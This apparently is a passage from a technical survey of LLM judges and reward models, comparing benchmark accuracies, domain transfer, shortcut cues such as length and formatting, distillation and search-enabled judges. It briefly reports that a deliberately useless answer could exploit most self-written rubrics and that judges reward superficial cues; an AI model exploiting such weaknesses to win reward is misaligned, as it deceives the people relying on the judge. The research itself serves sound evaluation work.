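ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, gets almost nine in ten pairs right on RewardBench but does not do much better than guessing on JudgeBench. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model with no special training as a judge, beat every earlier specialised judge in the comparison on JudgeBench, though several of them beat it on RewardBench. Every judge scored lower on JudgeBench, so the gap between the two benchmarks is partly due to difficulty. But difficulty alone cannot explain why judges with nearly identical RewardBench scores are so far apart on JudgeBench. Skywork-Critic and JudgePanel, for example, differ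 by less than one point on RewardBench and by almost nine on JudgeBench.

JudgePanel has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than some of the judges it beat. Qian and colleagues had several strong models discuss real chatbot answers, kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the right verdict, and trained JudgePanel to write such discussions on its own. Reinforcement learning then improved its verdicts. Its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench was 68.0%, compared with 54.7% for Skywork-Critic. A small fine-tuned judge can therefore do well on both benchmarks, unlike the earlier specialised judges in the table.

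A judge's measured accuracy in a single domain can vary widely between benchmarks. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) reports that one generative reward model judged code with an accuracy of 95.0% on RewardBench, 71.3% on Themis, 68.5% on JudgeBench and 60.6% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in content. In mathematics, the same model scored 95.8% on RewardBench and 77.8% on JudgeBench. Someone who saw only the RewardBench scores would think the model judged code and mathematics about equally well, but on JudgeBench its accuracy was 9.3 percentage points lower for code.

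### Newer answers and unseen questions

Judges can also lose accuracy within a single domain. Singh and colleagues separately measured the effects of newer answers and unseen questions, using DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers.

They divided nine answer-writing models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. The strong models were mostly newer, so they stood in for models that appear after a judge's training. Singh and colleagues then trained one set of judges on weak answers and another on strong answers. Each set covered three base models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a combination of both. The table gives differences in consistent accuracy, in percentage points:

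| Comparison | Range of differences |
|---|---|
| Judges trained on weak answers: strong answers against weak answers | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| On strong answers: judges trained on strong answers against judges trained on weak ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| On weak answers: judges trained on strong answers against judges trained on weak ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Judges trained on strong answers: weak answers against strong answers | −3.4 to +1.9 |
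| New answers to unseen questions against new answers to training questions | −10.2 to +0.6 |

Every judge trained on weak answers lost accuracy on strong ones, and familiarity mattered more than difficulty. In the fourth row, judges trained on strong answers were more accurate on strong answers than on weak ones in eight cases out of nine. This is good evidence against the explanation that strong models simply make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to spot.

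Retraining on strong answers always helped, by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning alone and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with DPO, either alone or combined with supervised fine-tuning. The retrained judges remained usable on weak answers, where the worst loss was 3.3 points and some judges improved. This suggests that a developer can replace an old judge and still compare new models with earlier ones.

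Retraining from scratch may also be unnecessary. Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on weak answers and continued training them on strong ones. On strong answers, a judge trained from scratch had been 4.3 to 7.0 points ahead of the old judge. The extra training cut this lead to 3.3 points for one base model, 0.7 for another and zero for the third.

Unseen problems caused the largest losses in accuracy. For 17 of 18 judges, accuracy was lower on new answers to unseen problems than on new answers to training problems from the same collection. The 24-billion-parameter model had the largest drop, at 10.2 points. Training on a problem probably lets a judge remember something about its solution, which makes later answers to that problem easier to check. A test that reuses training problems will therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy on unseen problems, even if all the answers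 are new. But a developer who knows which problems the judge will face, such as those in a fixed benchmark, can benefit from training on them.

These effects are modest compared with Prometheus's collapse in a new format. They are easy to miss because a judge that loses five points still produces plausible verdicts.

### Mathematical judges in other subjects

A process reward model scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1 for correctness. Most of these models have been trained on mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the ability to check reasoning carries over to other subjects.

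Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question in a set of about 150 multiple-choice questions in each of 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a college-level test. The baseline was majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. Weighted majority voting counts each solution's vote in proportion to its score, which is the lowest score the reward model gave any of its steps.

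Suppose three solutions answer B, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two answer C, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. Majority voting picks B by three votes to two. Weighted voting picks C because its scores add up to 1.7, against 0.6 for B. If the reward model gave every solution the same score, weighted voting would also pick B, so any difference between the two methods comes from the reward model.

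Zeng and colleagues reported these results for two reward models trained on mathematics:

| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
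| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Scores improved in physics and chemistry, probably because many of their questions involve calculation. In psychology, history and philosophy, scores rose by at most 0.7 points, or about one question in 150. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the better of the two in mathematics, raised the average over all other subjects by only 0.7 points.

Weighted voting is a weak test of a reward model because the result also depends heavily on how many votes each answer gets. Even with a useless reward model, it would do about as well as a plain majority vote. Best-of-N selection depends entirely on the reward model's scores. Under that method, the mathematical reward models failed to beat a plain majority vote outside mathematics, even in the group of subjects that includes physics and chemistry.

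Newer results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM show what goes wrong. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports its performance on MR-Ben, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in worked solutions:

| Subject | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.5% | 71.1% | 55.5 |
| Physics | 24.4% | 71.8% | 36.4 |
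| Biology | 13.2% | 86.1% | 22.8 |

The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it is low if either one is low. In physics and biology, the reward model still accepts most correct solutions but misses most mistakes. In biology, it correctly judged only about one in eight flawed solutions. A developer who used it to filter biology data would keep most of the flawed solutions along with the correct ones.

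Zeng and colleagues trained their own reward model on many subjects, and it did better outside mathematics. This suggests that step-by-step checking can work in those subjects with suitable training data.

### How RewardBench 2 separates domains

RewardBench 2 tests a judge on six domains and reports a score for each. Malik and colleagues built it from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that had not appeared in public datasets. This matters because a judge may have seen an older benchmark's prompts during training. The answers came from 20 models, except for a few that people wrote.

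For five of the domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the judge must put the right one first. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers established which answers were right in a different way for each domain:

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers separated right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate |
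| Precise instructions | 160 | Programs checked constraints such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among solutions, then a manual check of every example |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics for when to comply or refuse, then a manual check |
| Staying on topic | 495 | Wrong answers came from models responding to a slightly altered request |
| Several right answers | 102 | The researchers wrote the examples and checked them by hand |

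The last domain differs in using prompts with several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a judge should not strongly prefer red to green. The score depends on whether the judge ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, which can hide large differences. In the 2025 results, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model with 27 billion parameters, averaged 76.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5. From the averages alone, the two look almost interchangeable:

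| Domain | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 78.5 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 37.2 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 70.0 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 95.8 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 95.4 | 80.5 |
| Several right answers | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| **Average of all six** | **76.7** | **79.5** |
| Average of precise instructions and mathematics | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| Average of the other four | 88.2 | 81.3 |

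QRM is 22 points behind on precise instructions and mathematics but seven points ahead on the other four domains, so the differences nearly cancel out in the overall average.

Which judge is better depends on the requests it will receive. The benchmark gives precise instructions and mathematics a third of the total weight. If they made up less than about 24% of a developer's requests, QRM would have the higher average. Counting every prompt equally would also put QRM ahead of Gemini, 83.0 to 80.4, because the two domains where QRM is weak have relatively few prompts. Neither weighting is correct in general, so a developer should weight the domain scores by the requests its own model gets.

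Some domain scores are also imprecise because they come from few prompts. With 160 prompts, a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points, so a difference of three or four points on precise instructions could easily be chance. QRM's 25-point deficit is too large to be explained that way.

A judge that is weak in one domain can still be useful. Programs can check whether responses follow many kinds of precise instructions, as they did when Malik and colleagues built the test. A developer could therefore use QRM to judge safety and whether a response stays on topic, and use a program to check letter counts. Mathematics problems without a known answer are harder to check with a program.

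Later scores are just as uneven. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the 2025 results with an average of 84.1 but scored 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics. The generative reward model in *RM-OPD*, from October 2026, scored 79.2 in mathematics and 70.2 in safety, compared with the Skywork model's 77.6 and 96.7. Stanford AIMS Lab, whose *Reward Modeling* database lists RewardBench 2 results for 188 models, does not consider the benchmark saturated.

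Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because some researchers change the test. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the questions with several right answers and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 examples for developing its judging instructions. Its averages therefore cover five domains and fewer prompts than the original test.

### Safety, creative writing and the limits of the benchmarks

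Testing judges on a broader range of requests can change which one scores highest. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses real user requests in 49 scenarios, 37 about being helpful and 12 about avoiding harm. In one part of the test, the judge chooses between two answers, and in another it must rank the best answer above every other answer in a list.

Many judges were much better at judging one of the two goals, helpfulness or harmlessness, than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest for helpfulness, with 83.8% on pairs and 70.5% on lists, but got only 51.8% on the harmlessness lists. GPT-4o was more balanced, with 63.9% on the helpfulness lists and 68.2% on the harmlessness lists, and came first overall. However, an older GPT-4 model had labelled the data, which may have favoured GPT-4o. Those labels matched human choices on only 75% to 78% of a sample, so small differences between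 judges mean little.

RMB's rankings also differ from those of RewardBench 2. Of two earlier Skywork reward models that appear on both benchmarks, the 27-billion-parameter model scores higher on RewardBench 2, by 75.8 to 73.1, but the 8-billion-parameter model scores higher on RMB, by 69.3% to 60.2%.

Creative writing is largely missing from these comparisons. JudgeBench doesn't cover it, and RewardBench 2 includes some writing requests only to test whether the answer stays on topic, so a dull story about the right subject would pass. Zhou and colleagues note that standards differ between kinds of request, since people who ask for a summary usually want it short and people who ask for a story may not. But the main results of their benchmark, RMB, combine all 37 helpfulness scenarios, so a judge could be poor at stories and still rank highly.

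Raychev and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect evidence. Before training on stories, their small judge agreed with the larger, story-trained judge only ten percentage points more often than chance, so general training had apparently taught it little about which stories the larger judge would prefer. Agreement was much higher after training on stories, but it still reflects only the taste of Reddit voters. Testing a judge for a wider public would require a wider group of readers to choose between stories.

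## Why a judge trained on one domain transfers badly, and how to train a broader one

A judge learns whatever helps it tell better answers from worse ones in its training data. This can be a superficial feature such as length, a standard that doesn't apply in other domains, or the ability to check one kind of fact. The remedy depends on which of these is causing the poor transfer.

### Surface cues

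If most of the better answers in a judge's training data are also longer, the judge can get most pairs right by scoring long answers higher, without learning what makes an answer good. *DynaCF* (2026) calls this shortcut learning and lists length, formatting, verbosity, confident wording and template-like phrases as common shortcuts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the answers annotators choose tend to be long, which makes length an easy shortcut to learn.

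The cues that distinguish right answers from wrong ones differ by domain. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for these cues in RewardBench 2. In mathematics, a teacherly opening was a sign of the right answer. In factuality, markdown headers were a useful cue, and in staying on topic, the wrong answers had distinctive lengths and formatting. For precise instructions, the search tested 95 candidate cues and none worked. A judge that has learned to reward teacherly openings in mathematics gets no help from them when it compares two apology notes. These results show which cues the data contain, but not how much any judge relies on them.

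A developer can try to remove a cue by balancing the data, for example by adding pairs in which the shorter answer is better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, balancing weakened the link between length and reward, but it also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. The judge may also switch to another cue that correlates with quality in the data, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user's opinions.

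*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes adding ties, which are pairs where neither answer is better, to the training data. If two equally good answers differ in length, a tie teaches the model that length alone shouldn't change the score. Some ties reduce the model's reliance on cues such as length more than others do, so the method selects ties by their estimated effect.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

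The way a judge computes its score also affects how much it relies on particular words. An ordinary scalar reward model is *explicit*, meaning that it has a final layer for turning the model's internal state into a score. DPO yields an *implicit* reward model as a by-product, because the trained policy can score an answer by how much more probable the answer has become:

reward = β × ln(P_trained / P_reference)

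P_trained is the probability of the answer after training, P_reference is its probability before training, and β is a fixed constant. If training has tripled the probability of an apology note, the note's reward is β × ln 3, or about 1.1β.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two types using the same data, the same Bradley-Terry loss and the same six starting models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat answers, and another on mathematical solutions. To test the chat judges on new wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. For the mathematics judges, the change of wording came from a different mathematics benchmark. The table gives average accuracies:

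| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

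Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording. The mathematics results strongly support this, since the implicit models' accuracy fell from 97.2% to little better than guessing, while the explicit models lost none. The chat results are weaker evidence because the explicit models lost more points than the implicit ones after paraphrase and translation, although they remained more accurate.

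A smaller experiment isolates the effect of wording. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both types of model to prefer agreement. Both types ranked those answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so training had taught them to prefer the disagreeing paraphrase almost every time.

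The mathematics of training explains how this can happen. After one update on a preference pair, the score that an explicit model gives to some other answer changes by

Δr = η × g × ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

Here each h is the model's internal state after reading a prompt and an answer, η is the step size, and g is one minus the probability that the model already gave to the annotator's choice. The angle brackets are an inner product, which is large and positive when two vectors point in similar directions. An answer's score therefore rises if its internal state is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected answer's. Paraphrases usually have similar internal states, so their scores rise together.

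An implicit model's reward depends on the probability of each token, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Making "sorry" more likely at some point in an apology note takes probability away from alternatives such as "apologies". An update in favour of one note can thus lower the reward of another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues derived these results on the assumption that the internal states stay fixed during training, but they trained all the parameters in their experiments and still found implicit models to be more sensitive to wording.

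They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The models had to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models were right 99.3% of the time and the explicit ones 98.0%, although the implicit models could not produce a single correct route.

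The result was different when the domain changed. The implicit chat judges were ten points more accurate than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for later work. Both types of mathematics judge were close to chance on chat and code. An explicit final layer therefore protects well against new wording, but it doesn't make a mathematics judge useful in other domains.

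### Conflicting standards

Training one judge on several domains can cause a different problem. Judging mathematics requires checking each step of a derivation, while judging safety requires considering what the user intends and whether a refusal is justified. If one model learns both, every update for one domain changes parameters that the model also uses for the other.

*RM-OPD* gives a formula for the effect. Let L_e be the loss on domain e, and g_e its gradient, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Let λ_d be the weight of domain d in the training mixture and η the step size. One step of mixed training changes the loss on domain e by approximately

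ΔL_e ≈ −η [ λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d ⟨g_e, g_d⟩ ]

where the sum runs over all the other domains. The first term is the effect of the domain's own training data, which always lowers the loss. The inner products in the second term are positive when another domain's gradient points in a similar direction and negative when it points the opposite way. If the negative terms are large enough, the step makes the judge worse at domain e.

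Suppose that a judge has only two parameters and that mathematics and safety each have a weight of 0.5. The mathematics gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−2, 1), so their inner product is −2. The changes in loss are:

- mathematics: −η (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × −2) = +0.5η
- safety: −η (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × −2) = −1.5η

The average loss falls, so a developer who watches only the average will think training is going well while the judge gets worse at mathematics.

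*RM-OPD* reports what happened to a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters as its training data grew from one domain to three. These are its accuracies on RewardBench:

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

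Training the judge on mathematics improved its performance on code but worsened it on safety. Adding safety data raised its safety score above the level before mathematics training, but by then its mathematics score had fallen almost four points from its peak.

This test uses only 447 mathematics questions from RewardBench, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Averages over four benchmarks per domain are more reliable. In those averages, training on mathematics alone still lowered safety accuracy, from 59.9% to 56.3%. Adding code to the training data slightly raised mathematics accuracy, from 83.9% to 84.7%, and then adding safety lowered it to 81.8%. So the conflict in this experiment is mainly between safety and mathematics.

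Accuracy is only indirect evidence of conflicting gradients. A mixed dataset also has a smaller proportion of mathematics, which could explain some of the loss in that domain. That smaller proportion cannot explain why safety accuracy fell below its starting level, since the starting model hadn't trained on any of this safety data either.

### Mixing data sources

Training on a mixture of domains is still the simplest way to broaden a judge. Training on all three domains raised the starting model's accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, by 8 points in mathematics, 9 in code and 15 in safety.

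Mixing subjects in the training data also helps judges that check each step of a solution. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports that in nine subjects far from mathematics, Zeng and colleagues' multi-subject judge improved on a plain majority vote by 2.2%, compared with 0.5% for judges trained on mathematics. The extra data needn't come from the target subject. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, a mathematics judge retrained with planning problems caught 18.4% of flawed biology solutions, up from 13.2%. But it accepted fewer of the correct ones, and its combined score in physics didn't improve.

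Including data from a domain in the training mixture can fail to improve accuracy in that domain. When *RM-OPD* repeated mixed training with a different starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's accuracy on the safety pairs in RMB fell from 78.4% to 72.2%, even though a third of the mixture was safety data. A specialist trained only on the safety data scored 79.0%, so the data alone cannot explain the drop.

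### Distilling specialists into one judge

*RM-OPD* takes its name from a method that keeps the domains apart at first and then combines them. The developers train three specialist judges and use them to teach a single student:

1. They train one specialist each for mathematics, code and safety. All three start from the same model, and each learns from about 25,000 preference pairs with a reward for correct verdicts.
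2. The student also starts from that model. It writes eight judgments of each pair it receives.
3. The specialist for the pair's domain reads the student's judgment and computes the probability that it would have given to each token.
4. Each token earns a signal equal to ln(P_specialist) − ln(P_student). If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the signal is +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the signal is −1.39, and training makes it less likely.
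5. The developers weight these signals so that every domain has the same influence.

The student is trained without the annotators' preference labels. A specialist with a consistent standard gives it separate feedback on each token of its critique, whereas an ordinary verdict reward gives every token the same credit or blame.

The weighting matters because judgments are longer in some domains than in others. Mathematics accounted for 63% of the tokens that the student wrote, and safety for 15%. To give each domain a third of the influence, mathematics tokens get a weight of about 0.5 and safety tokens about 2.3. Without the weighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety, and hardly changed in mathematics.

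Each specialist also gets a list of criteria for its domain, which the student doesn't get. The mathematics list, for example, includes an instruction to solve the problem before comparing the answers. Giving the specialists these lists raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 points and made its judgments 26% longer.

The table compares the methods on the four-benchmark averages:

| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
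|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Mixed training | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Three separate specialists | 86.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| RM-OPD | 86.0% | 73.9% | 78.6% |

The student nearly matched the mathematics and code specialists and beat the safety specialist. The comparison with mixed training is fair in that both methods used the same starting model and data, but RM-OPD also needs three specialist training runs.

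The results with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were weaker. The student averaged 75.4% over 16 test sets, compared with 71.5% for mixed training and 77.4% for the specialists. On RMB's safety pairs, it scored 73.9%, better than mixed training but below the untrained model's 78.4%.

None of the specialists covered chat or writing. On RM-Bench's chat questions, the starting model scored 59.4%, mixed training 58.1% and RM-OPD 61.0%. RM-OPD also beat mixed training by 5.3 points at picking the best creative-writing answer from a list, but mixed training did better at choosing between two pieces of writing, 67.7% to 65.0%. Distillation reduces interference between domains, but these results are weak evidence that it helps with domains outside the training data.

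The method has practical limits too. The specialists must expose their token probabilities and share the student's tokenizer, which rules out most proprietary judges. Each request goes to only one specialist, even if it needs two kinds of expertise, as a request for potentially harmful code does. The student also learns its specialists' mistakes.

### A small adapter for each domain

Qian and colleagues added a method to JudgePanel for developers who already have a good general judge and need it to work in one more domain. The method uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original judge, so training for one domain can't permanently damage performance in the others.

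The developer starts with a few hundred labelled cases from the new domain and has a panel of strong models discuss them, as in JudgePanel's original training. The adapter then learns from 200 to 500 of the discussions that reach the right verdict. Qian and colleagues trained one adapter for each of four benchmarks, using data from related but separate sources:

| Benchmark | JudgePanel | With an adapter |
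|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| RewardBench | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| PPE | 45.6% | 46.7% |

Even 200 cases helped, and using more than 500 added little. These gains are useful for so little data, but JudgePanel was already the best judge in the comparison on all four benchmarks. The experiment doesn't show whether 200 cases would make a judge usable in a new domain where its accuracy is close to chance.

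Writing the discussions takes the most compute, since the panel's models have 260 billion parameters in total. Earlier in JudgePanel's training, after supervised fine-tuning on chatbot conversations, the judge scored 83.8% on RM-Bench if it had learned from discussions and 76.3% if it had learned only from labels. On RewardBench, the difference was only 1.7 points. To reduce compute, Qian and colleagues suggest that future work train adapters directly on labels.

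The developer also has to decide which adapter to use for each request. This is easy when testing a customer-service chatbot and harder for a general chat model, which may get a coding question and a request for a poem in the same conversation.

### Putting the standard in the prompt

The same answer can be good in one domain and bad in another. A customer-service chatbot should usually be brief, while a research assistant should give details. If one annotator prefers the short answer for the chatbot and another prefers the long answer for the research assistant, a judge trained only on their labels can't tell why the preferences differ. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, argue that training on a fixed set of preferences gives a judge one hidden standard, and that changing it requires new labels and more training.

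Yu and colleagues address this by including the standard in the judge's input. The judge reads a principle, such as "Favor responses using clear, concise language without any jargons", along with the prompt and several answers, then scores and ranks the answers by that principle. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set aside 50 for testing.

They trained the judge with GRPO. Most of its reward depends on how closely its scores and ranking match the reference, and large mistakes lower the reward more than small ones. If the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers lowers it more than swapping the last two. The remaining 15% is for a complete and consistent output.

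To test the judge, Yu and colleagues built RABench, a set of 1,002 rankings based on the 50 unseen principles. Ten models wrote the answers and four strong LLM judges ranked them. Two people then checked each ranking, and the team kept only those both accepted. They report that existing reward models did poorly on the unseen principles and that their own adapted without retraining. The test measures whether a judge agrees with other LLM judges about how well an answer follows a stated principle, which is narrower than agreeing with the users of a real product.

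A judge must also have learned to use such instructions. Prometheus, a 2023 judge, ignored a prompt about factuality, while the more recent judge by Yuan and colleagues changed its verdicts when they edited its rubric. The criteria must also be good. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a deliberately useless answer could exploit nearly 99% of the rubrics a model had written for its own tasks.

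Criteria specify what a judge should look for, but not how to recognise it. Instructing a judge trained on mathematics to check the facts in a biology answer will not help much if it lacks the relevant biology knowledge.

### Looking up the facts

A judge that lacks knowledge can search for it. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, built a judge that can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it compares two long answers. They created about 27,000 training pairs without human labels. A language model wrote a question about a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

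Hu and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO, rewarding it for the right verdict and adding a reward for choosing suitable tools only when the verdict was right. Without the tool reward, the judge stopped searching and guessed. When it got the tool reward regardless of the verdict, it searched far too much.

They compared it with RM-R1, a generative reward model without search, on new questions from the same three sources:

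| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 54.2% |
| RM-R1, with further training on the same 27,000 pairs | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 62.8% |
| OpenReward, 7 billion parameters | 91.3% |

The new training data raised RM-R1's accuracy by 14 points, and OpenReward scored another 23 points higher. Most of that remaining gap probably comes from search, since RM-R1 trained on the same pairs and should have learned any superficial differences that were enough to identify the better answer. However, the test favours a judge that searches, because the better answer was always based on the kind of document the search tools cover. Real requests don't always have such a source.

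OpenReward also did well on tests unlike its training data. It scored 79.4% on PandaLM's test of general instructions and 77.7% on RewardBench, compared with 72.7% and 68.3% for RM-R1. The RewardBench comparison is doubtful, however, because *RM-OPD* reports scores between 81% and 89% for the same RM-R1 model on the benchmark's mathematics, code and safety questions, which are too high to fit with an overall score of 68.3%. Hu and colleagues probably ran RM-R1 under less favourable conditions. A third judge, RRM-7B, did about as well as OpenReward without search, scoring slightly lower on PandaLM's test and slightly higher on RewardBench, but it had learned from 420,000 examples.

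A judge that uses tools can still be better in some domains than others. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that plan and use tools, reports that the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge scored 93.9% in safety, 91.9% in mathematics, 80.1% in chat and 69.0% in code on one benchmark. Search engines also can't settle subjective questions, such as which of two apology notes is warmer.

### Narrow judges that do transfer

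Some judges trained on a narrow range of data have worked well outside it. The clearest case is *ContextPRM*, which checks solutions step by step. An ordinary step-by-step judge reads the question and every step so far, then decides whether the latest step is correct. ContextPRM reads only the question, the previous step and the current one, and learns to decide whether the current step follows. For example, it takes little knowledge of law to spot the flaw in a solution that says, "The witness was nervous, so the contract is void."

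ContextPRM used GPT-4o mini to relabel Zeng and colleagues' data by this standard. The new labels marked an error in 24.7% of the solutions that the old labels had treated as entirely correct. With weighted voting, the resulting judge improved on a majority vote by 6.5% in the nine subjects far from mathematics, about three times the gain of Zeng and colleagues' judge. It also gained 6.3% with best-of-N selection. These gains required both the new labels and the shorter input, since either one alone added only about 0.5% to the older judge's results. In mathematics, the new judge was 2.2% worse than the older one.

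A version trained on a single non-mathematical subject also beat Zeng and colleagues' judge, which was trained on many subjects. This is good evidence that the right training target can matter more than a wide range of subjects. But the single-subject judge started from a model that had already learned to check mathematical solutions, so its training was broader than one subject.

Mathematics and code also seem to help each other. In *RM-OPD*'s experiments, training on mathematics alone raised average accuracy in code from 62.9% to 68.6%. *ReCode* (2025) reports transfer in the other direction, using a reward model for reasoning from its coding experiments to train a policy on mathematics. The policy's accuracy was 7.4% higher, in relative terms, than that of a policy trained without rewards for its reasoning. This shows that the reward model was useful in mathematics, but not how accurately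 it judged.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that training a judge only to tell correct answers from incorrect ones does not push it to learn anything specific to mathematics, so its skill should carry over to every domain. The paper's main evidence is *JudgeRLVR* (2026), in which a model first learns to judge mathematical solutions and then to write them. That model answered science and coding questions better than one trained only to write solutions, but these results do not measure its accuracy as a judge. *RM-OPD*'s mathematics judge also learned only from whether its verdicts were right, yet it became worse at judging safety.

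In the successful cases, the old and new domains have similar standards. A mathematical solution, a program and an answer to a law exam can all fail because one step doesn't follow from the last, and a judge that has learned to detect this can use the skill in all three. Mathematics judges did badly on safety and general chat, which depend on other standards. But similar standards aren't enough, because ordinary mathematics judges also missed most errors in physics and biology, where answers are just as definite. ContextPRM suggests that the judge must also learn to check reasoning in a way that doesn't depend on the subject. None of these studies shows a narrow judge transferring to requests like the apology note, where the better answer is partly a matter of taste.

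## Whether a judge's benchmark score predicts how well it trains a model

The comparisons so far rank judges by their accuracy on fixed sets of answers, but a developer choosing a judge for training wants to know how good the resulting policy will be. Measuring this directly requires training a policy with each candidate judge, which costs too much for more than a few, so most developers go by benchmark scores. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the link between benchmark scores and policy performance as poorly understood. It cites experiments in which judges of similar accuracy produced policies that performed very differently.

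A judge's benchmark score can fail to predict how well it trains a model for two reasons. First, the benchmark's answers usually come from many models, but in training the judge scores only the policy's own answers, which tend to be alike and which change as training goes on. Second, benchmark accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores, so two judges that rank every answer identically can have different effects on the policy.

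### Choosing answers and training on them

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results in two uses of a judge, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 answers to each question from seven test sets covering mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, following precise instructions and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of the answers they picked, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

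Of the domain scores, factuality correlated most strongly with best-of-N results, and mathematics predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. The scores for staying on topic and for questions with several right answers correlated more weakly, probably because none of the seven test sets measures those skills directly.

The 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation, so the 0.87 correlation overstates how much the benchmark will help a developer choose between two good judges a point apart. Other benchmarks have much lower correlations. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N selection and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Two comparable tests had correlations between 0.03 and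 0.14.

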